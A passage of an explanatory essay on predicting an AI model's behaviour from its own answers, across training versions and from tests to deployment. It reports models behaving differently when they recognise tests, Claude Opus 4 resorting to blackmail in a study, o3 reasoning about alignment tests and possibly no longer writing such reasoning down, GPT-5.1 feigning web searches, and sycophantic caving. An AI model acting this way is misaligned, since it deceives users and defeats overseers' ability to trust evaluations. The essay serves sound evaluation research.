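These are artificial characters in fairly small models, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training data produce similar effects. The warmth study suggests that at least one link between traits matters in practice, since training models for a warmer tone also made them more sycophantic.

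The company can search for couplings cheaply by prompting. When the researchers instructed the document-trained models to show the first habit, rather than training them to, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of replies, compared with 0% in models that had not seen the documents. Before training its assistant to be agreeable, the company could instruct the current version to be agreeable and look for changes in behaviour other than caving. Finding none would not rule out a coupling, because a prompt may change behaviour less than training does.

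### Training a model on its own record

The company might hope to restore the link by teaching the assistant about its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, and the training changed the behaviour the models were being taught about.

The researchers measured how readily each model says yes by comparing, for 151 kinds of question, how often it endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" and when it meant answering "no". This difference varies a lot between models, so knowledge of assistants in general is little help in predicting it. In the training examples, a model saw several questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was its own measured rate. The researchers tested the models on 40 kinds of question held out of the training.

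| Model | Answers against own behaviour, before training | Answers against own new behaviour, after training | Answers against old behaviour, after training | Drift in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.463 | 0.934 | 0.736 | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.762 | 0.851 | 0.949 | 0.117 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.761 | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.173 | 0.719 | 0.713 | 0.042 |

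The first three columns of numbers are correlations. Drift is the size of the change in the yes-saying measure, so Llama's behaviour moved by about 27 percentage points and DeepSeek's by about 4.

All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour. But the training examples recorded how each model behaved before training, and they went out of date as training changed that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar use Llama as their example of this, but Qwen is the clearer example by correlation, because its answers correlated more strongly with its old behaviour than with its new behaviour. Llama's answers correlated more strongly with its new behaviour, but correlation ignores overall level, so the answers could still have stayed at the old level.

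Blandfort and Pawar argue that the less a model's behaviour drifts during one round of training, the more closely its answers match its new behaviour afterwards. Gemma's results fit this well. DeepSeek drifted least but still had the lowest correlation after training, so small drift doesn't guarantee accurate answers. A developer could measure the trained model again and repeat the process, but each round could change the behaviour again.

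The training also seems to have changed how well answers tracked caving, although the training questions did not come from the caving test. When the models could see the test items, the correlation between their answers and their caving rates rose from 0.35 to 0.53 in Llama and fell from 0.32 to 0.16 in DeepSeek. With only a few dozen subjects, differences of this size could be chance. If they are real, they could change predictions, because the slope of a fitted line equals the correlation times the spread of the caving rates divided by the spread of the answers. If both spreads stayed the same, Llama's slope would rise by about half. In the invented example, a slope of 0.8 would become 1.2, and a 10-point fall in answers would mean a 12-point fall in caving instead of an 8-point fall.

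Forecasts made without questioning the model can also get worse after further training. In one comparison, the correlation between Llama's behaviour and the cross-model baseline, which is based on other models' behaviour, fell from 0.70 to 0.53 after a related kind of fine-tuning. Other models are a worse guide to a model whose training has made it less typical.

### Why more versions are not simply more data

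Even with many past versions, a company can't tell whether some have learned to describe themselves more modestly by plotting one point for each, with its average answer and average caving rate, and fitting a single line. Two versions may both answer 10% but cave at different rates because of such a difference. Bernheim and colleagues' warning against treating each individual as a setting applies to model versions too.

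Answers can also track behaviour closely across versions of a model but be useless for predicting how behaviour varies within each version. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested whether a single model behaves more in line with the statements it agrees with more strongly. The relation was inconsistent, and negative for several traits. A line fitted across models would have the wrong slope for predicting in which settings such a model misbehaves.

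It is better to measure many settings in every version and let each version *v* have its own line:

Y_jv = a_v + b_v H_jv + ε_jv

The past intercepts and slopes then show how much the relation tends to change between versions. Suppose five past versions all had a slope of 0.8 but had intercepts of 0.09, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.19. The average line is still 0.14 + 0.8H, and the forecast for the new version is still 22%. But the new version will have its own intercept. If it varies as the earlier ones did, the 95% interval for the caving rate runs from about 10% to 34%, even if the company knows each past line perfectly. The old version's 30% lies inside that interval, so the company couldn't be confident that caving had fallen. Testing more subjects would not narrow the interval much, because its width comes from having only five versions.

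Intercepts may instead drift gradually from one version to the next. Lucas discusses a model in which coefficients take a small random step each period. Its forecasts can be accurate for the next period but are worthless for the distant future. If each update typically shifts the intercept by 2 points in a random direction, the typical total shift after nine updates is 6 points. If intercepts drift this way, the company should use the line from its latest version and refit it at every release.

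### Tests a developer can run

The company can look for past changes in the relation by combining two earlier versions in one regression:

Y = a + bH + cV + d(H × V) + ε

V is 0 for the earlier version and 1 for the later one. If invariance held between them, *c* and *d* are both zero. An estimate of *c* far from zero means the line moved up or down, and an estimate of *d* far from zero means its slope changed.

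With five subjects per version and as much scatter as in the invented table, the slopes would have to differ by about 0.3 for the difference to be significant, so a non-significant result is not enough to show that the relation has survived. The company should decide in advance how large an error would change its decision, then check whether the confidence intervals rule out an error of that size.

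Next, the company should fit its line without any data from one past training change, forecast the result of that change, and repeat this for each of the others. Leaving out random subjects is too easy a test, because the remaining subjects from the same version already show where that version's line lies. The company should also leave out whole types of training. If every past change used example conversations, success on all of them is weak evidence that the forecast will work for a change that uses self-descriptions.

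Each forecast should compete with the assumption of no change. One way to score this is

skill = 1 − Σ(actual − forecast)² / Σ(actual − old rate)²

where the sums run over the training changes left out. A perfect method scores 1, and a method no better than assuming no change scores 0. For the two repairs that Vaugrante and colleagues tried, the simple lines described above would have scored about 0.05, despite the correlation of 0.90 across versions.

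Once the new version exists, the company can plot its answers against the old ones to check overlap. Answers that have bunched together, especially at 0%, are suspicious because the assistant may have learned a stock reply. Even when the answers overlap well, the forecast can still fail if the assistant's reporting has changed. In the invented example, the new answers lie within the old range in the first three rows of the table, but the forecast is right in only one of them.

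Only measurements of the new version can distinguish those rows. If the company draws test conversations at random from all the subjects, about 200 are enough to tell a caving rate of 22% from one of 30%. Telling 22% from 26% takes roughly four times as many, because the difference is half as large. The sample should include some subjects with low answers and some with high ones, so that a change in slope can be detected. The company can then shift the line to match the sample. Economic forecasters were already making such corrections when Lucas wrote, and he credits them with making the forecasts better than the published equations alone would have produced.

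At this point the company may not need the hypothetical answers for a short test like caving, because it can easily run a few hundred conversations and measure the average rate directly. The answers are more useful when each setting requires a long agentic test, because they help the company estimate the average over many settings from measurements in a few. If the answers have a correlation *r* with the new version's behaviour, the company needs roughly 1 − r² times as many measured settings for the same precision. With the correlation of 0.75 from the snack experiment, 22 settings would give the same precision as 50 without the answers. With the 0.37 that Blandfort and Pawar found for caving, the company would need 43.

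## When the relation survives the move from test to deployment

A few hundred test conversations with the new version can reveal that training has broken the fitted line. They can't show whether the assistant treats users as it treats testers. In the loan study, the economists fitted their relation on money that visitors really lent, whereas the company has fitted its line on caving rates measured in tests. Even if the weights never change again, the forecast needs a second kind of invariance, between contexts:

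E(Y_test | H = h) = E(Y_use | H = h)

A relation found in testing can fail in deployment because the model recognises the test and behaves differently in it. It can also fail because users' conversations differ from tests in length, tools and stakes, or because the short question put to the model omits something that affects its choices in deployment.

### Recognised tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or implicit, that someone is testing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They showed the model complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning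 mostly referred to the format, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

A test of caving that uses exam questions would probably be just as easy to spot. But a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while answering. Williams and colleagues therefore also counted how often GPT-5.2 mentioned alignment tests unprompted in its written reasoning. It did so in 1.2% of samples in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, in 0.018% of production samples, and never in capability tests.

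Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment suggests that a model's behaviour varies with whether it thinks it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often in runs where it said the scenario was real than in runs where it said it was being tested. This comparison doesn't show that the belief caused the difference, because the runs were grouped by what the model said. An implausible detail could have made it doubt the scenario and also given it less reason to blackmail anyone.

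Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, avoided this problem by keeping the request fixed and changing only the framing. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests. On average the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told the situation was real. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance slightly more than warning them about a grader did, so the company can't reproduce deployment by adding a sentence that says "this is real".

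The word "hypothetical" itself changed how models responded. In one small DeepSeek model, tested on 2,587 matched pairs of prompts, firm refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the task was framed as hypothetical. Compliance hardly changed (11.2% against 11.4%), and most of the lost refusals became ambiguous replies. In Qwen2-7B, a hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30 points.

The effect of awareness also depends on what the model thinks the test is for. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. To check whether these thoughts caused the difference, they inserted sentences expressing them into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of 11 sentences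 moved compliance in the predicted direction. An assistant might likewise hold firm if it takes an objection for a test of accuracy but give in if it takes it for a test of courtesy, so the company can't assume that tests make its assistant look better than it is.

A model can become more aware of being tested during training that has nothing to do with safety. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and that these thoughts influenced its behaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces them to reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. During that stage, the share of tests in which the model reasoned about being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests and stayed at zero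 in capability tests. So even if one version of a model behaves much the same in tests and in deployment, the next version may not.

Some recent measurements are more reassuring. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model called Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as on deployment prompts, except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). But this measure captures only what a model writes down. In one of o3's test scenarios, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% after later training, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking this way or had only stopped writing it down.

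### How a good fit can mislead

If awareness changed every caving rate by the same amount, the line would be too low or too high, but its slope would be right. The forecast effect of a training change that did not change awareness would therefore also be right. The problem is more serious when awareness varies between settings and affects both answers and choices.

Let U_j be the caving rate with real users in subject *j*, and let r_j be the amount by which recognising the test lowers it. The tested rate is then Y_j = U_j − r_j. Suppose that the same cues make the assistant give more modest answers, so that H_j = m − s·r_j, where *m* and *s* are constants. If the assistant caves equally often with users in every subject, so that U_j is always U, substituting for r_j gives

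Y_j = (U − m/s) + H_j / s

This relation has a correlation of 1, although the answers contain no information about which subjects are weak spots in deployment.

The earlier invented data could have arisen in nearly this way. The table below shows the old version's answers and tested rates, and the last column adds invented rates with users.

| Subject (invented data) | Answer | Tested rate | Rate predicted by the line | Rate with users |
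|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Chemistry | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| History | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Economics | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Medicine | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The law items look most like an exam, so the assistant recognises them as a test and holds firm. The medicine items read like a patient's questions, and the assistant behaves almost as it does with users. Its answers correlate with the tested rates at 0.98, but a line fitted to the last column would be almost flat.

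Suppose the company's training only makes the assistant better at spotting tests. The assistant then says it would cave less often, the line forecasts less caving, and new tests confirm the forecast. But the assistant still caves to users as often as before. Leaving out past training changes, plotting the overlap and measuring the new version in a few subjects would all miss the error, because each compares tests with other tests.

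### Vaguer requests, different tools, higher stakes

Even a model that does not detect that it is being tested can behave differently in deployment, because users write differently from testers. *RealSWE* (2026) compared seven models on programming problems in their original wording and as realistic user requests, which leave out much of the detail. Every model solved fewer problems when given the user requests, losing 10.3% to 16.2% of its original score. A single correction would not fit every model, because the losses differed enough to move MiMo V2.5 Pro from fourth place to second. They also varied substantially with the type of task.

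Williams and colleagues offer something rarer, a fitted relation between test results and behaviour in use. OpenAI regularly tests its models on "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations where earlier models responded badly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average production traffic. A fitted relation might still have converted one into the other. For each kind of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues fitted

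log(production rate) = α log(test failure rate) + β

on three earlier models and used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4.

The figures for hateful content show how unstable such a relation can be.

| Model | Failures on challenging prompts | Hateful content per 100,000 production replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |

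GPT-5.4 failed the test half as often as GPT-5 but produced hateful content more than three times as often in use. A line fitted to the first three models predicts roughly 19 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about half the actual rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line with two coefficients, and the users and system prompts changed between releases as well as the models. Across all kinds of disallowed content, the test correctly predicted whether the production rate would rise or fall in 7 of the 13 cases where that rate changed by at least half. In three of the six misses, the test had found no failures in either model, so it could not predict a direction.

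Tools are another source of error. GPT-5.1 developed a habit, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. The forecast used real conversations, so artificial prompts did not cause the error. Most of it came from differences between their simulated environment and the real product. With a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

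Differences in stakes are harder to remove. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a tool with implausible output, from suspicion caused by the task itself. They summarised tasks from records of real programming work with Claude Code and had models carry them out in a simulated environment. The best model tested could tell which of two records was the evaluation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models could pick out the evaluation more easily when the simulated task offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

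Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task does no harm if the same task would cause the same suspicion in deployment. This helps the company, because users object to correct answers every day. It helps much less with sabotage or blackmail, because few deployed models have yet faced such situations, so there is little real behaviour to compare with the tests.

### What a short question leaves out

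A related problem arises in conjoint experiments, which are surveys where respondents choose between invented options described by a few attributes, such as two candidates with a stated age, gender and tax policy. Fu and Li (2025) argue in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* that such a description directs people's attention to the attributes it includes.

In their model, a person values an option by a weighted sum of its attributes, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on that add up to 1. If the questionnaire mentions only the first *k* attributes, those have to share all the weight. Provided that their relative importance stays the same, each one's effect is larger than in life by the factor

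1 / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_k)

Suppose a short question gives the assistant only the subject and the user's objection, and these two factors carry 40% of the weight in determining its behaviour in real conversations. The other 60% belongs to factors the question omits, such as how long the conversation has lasted and how upset the user seems. If the two stated factors carry all the weight in the assistant's answer, a more forceful objection changes that answer 2.5 times as much as it changes behaviour with users.

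A line fitted on behaviour with users would correct for this exaggeration through its slope. A line fitted on tests may not, because a bare test item leaves out the same details as the hypothetical question. The model's answers and its test choices would then be exaggerated to the same degree, so the line would look accurate on tests, but its forecasts of effects in deployment would be 2.5 times too large.

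Fu and Li also describe a distortion that rescaling cannot correct. People give extra weight to whatever stands out, so changing one attribute can alter the weight of the others and even reverse the sign of an effect. In their experiment, 1,200 Americans chose between candidates described by two to ten attributes. The estimated effect of a candidate's gender was 0.15 with two attributes, 0.03 with six and −0.08 with eight. When the candidates differed only slightly, so that nothing stood out much, the effect stayed positive. If dilution of attention were the only cause, the effect would have shrunk steadily as attributes were added, but it was 0.45 with two attributes, 0.10 with eight and 0.27 with ten.

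All these choices were hypothetical. They show that effects depend on what a questionnaire mentions, but they don't show how far the questionnaire departs from a real election. Fu and Li cite research on that gap from Brazil, where voters punished corruption in a survey but did not act on the same information about their own mayor. Language models may not share human limits of attention, but they too can respond only to what the prompt contains.

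Fu and Li advise researchers to find out first which attributes matter in real decisions and to include only those, because an irrelevant attribute can attract attention by being unexpected. The company could read real conversations in which its assistant gave in, note what came before, and put that into its questions. This is not enough for long agentic tasks because, as Blandfort and Pawar note, even the exact test item shows only the opening state.

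### Fitting and checking the relation on real use

The most direct remedy is to measure choices in real user conversations. Williams and colleagues do this with a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the candidate model write the next reply. A grading model then counts the misbehaviour. After release, they apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the results. GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as evaluations about as rarely as it did real ones.

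Across 60 combinations of model and behaviour, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, largely because some behaviours are always far more common than others. A baseline for comparison assumes that each behaviour's rate stays the same as in the previous model. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than this baseline for 11 of 20 behaviours, but no better on average. They did better among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, where they were more accurate than the baseline for 8.

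The company could adapt this method by searching its logs for conversations in which a user objected to a correct answer. It would regenerate the assistant's next reply many times to measure how often it gives in (Y). Separately, it would show the assistant the same conversation and ask how often it would give in (H). A line fitted to these pairs would at least describe behaviour in real contexts. As with tests, asking would still save money only for behaviour that takes many steps.

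Such behaviour is also the hardest to replay, since a developer can't run an unreleased agent on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had no further help, a judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% (50% means indistinguishable) when the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. *TraceDance* (2026) instead builds behavioural tests from records of agents' real work without replaying the environment, so it can cover private tools.

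Privacy limits what a developer can sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allowed it, removed identifying information, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Their forecasts therefore best represent the kinds of traffic they kept. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

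Where real conversations are unavailable, the company can vary the realism of its tests and check whether the relation changes. It could put the same objections into bare exam items, invented chats, and chats modelled closely on real ones, then fit a slope for each. If the slopes were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, a 10-point fall in the answers would mean 8, 5 or 3 points less caving, and the slope from the exam items would be a poor guide to behaviour in deployment. Equal slopes would be encouraging, provided that the chats modelled on real ones seemed more realistic to the assistant. The company can check this as Souly and colleagues did, by asking the model to tell the tests from real records.

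Changing the whole situation is safer than adding a label. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when it detects a test. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The company also cannot measure awareness once and subtract it. Nayan and colleagues compared several measures of awareness across models, and only 1 of 15 correlations between the measures was significant.

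The company should also forecast each context separately. Suppose it expects the assistant to cave in 20% of homework chats and 40% of health chats when users object. If 70% of the objections come from homework chats and the rest from health chats, the overall rate is 26%. If the split becomes even, the rate rises to 30% even though the assistant hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. A single overall figure would mix such shifts with the effect of the training.
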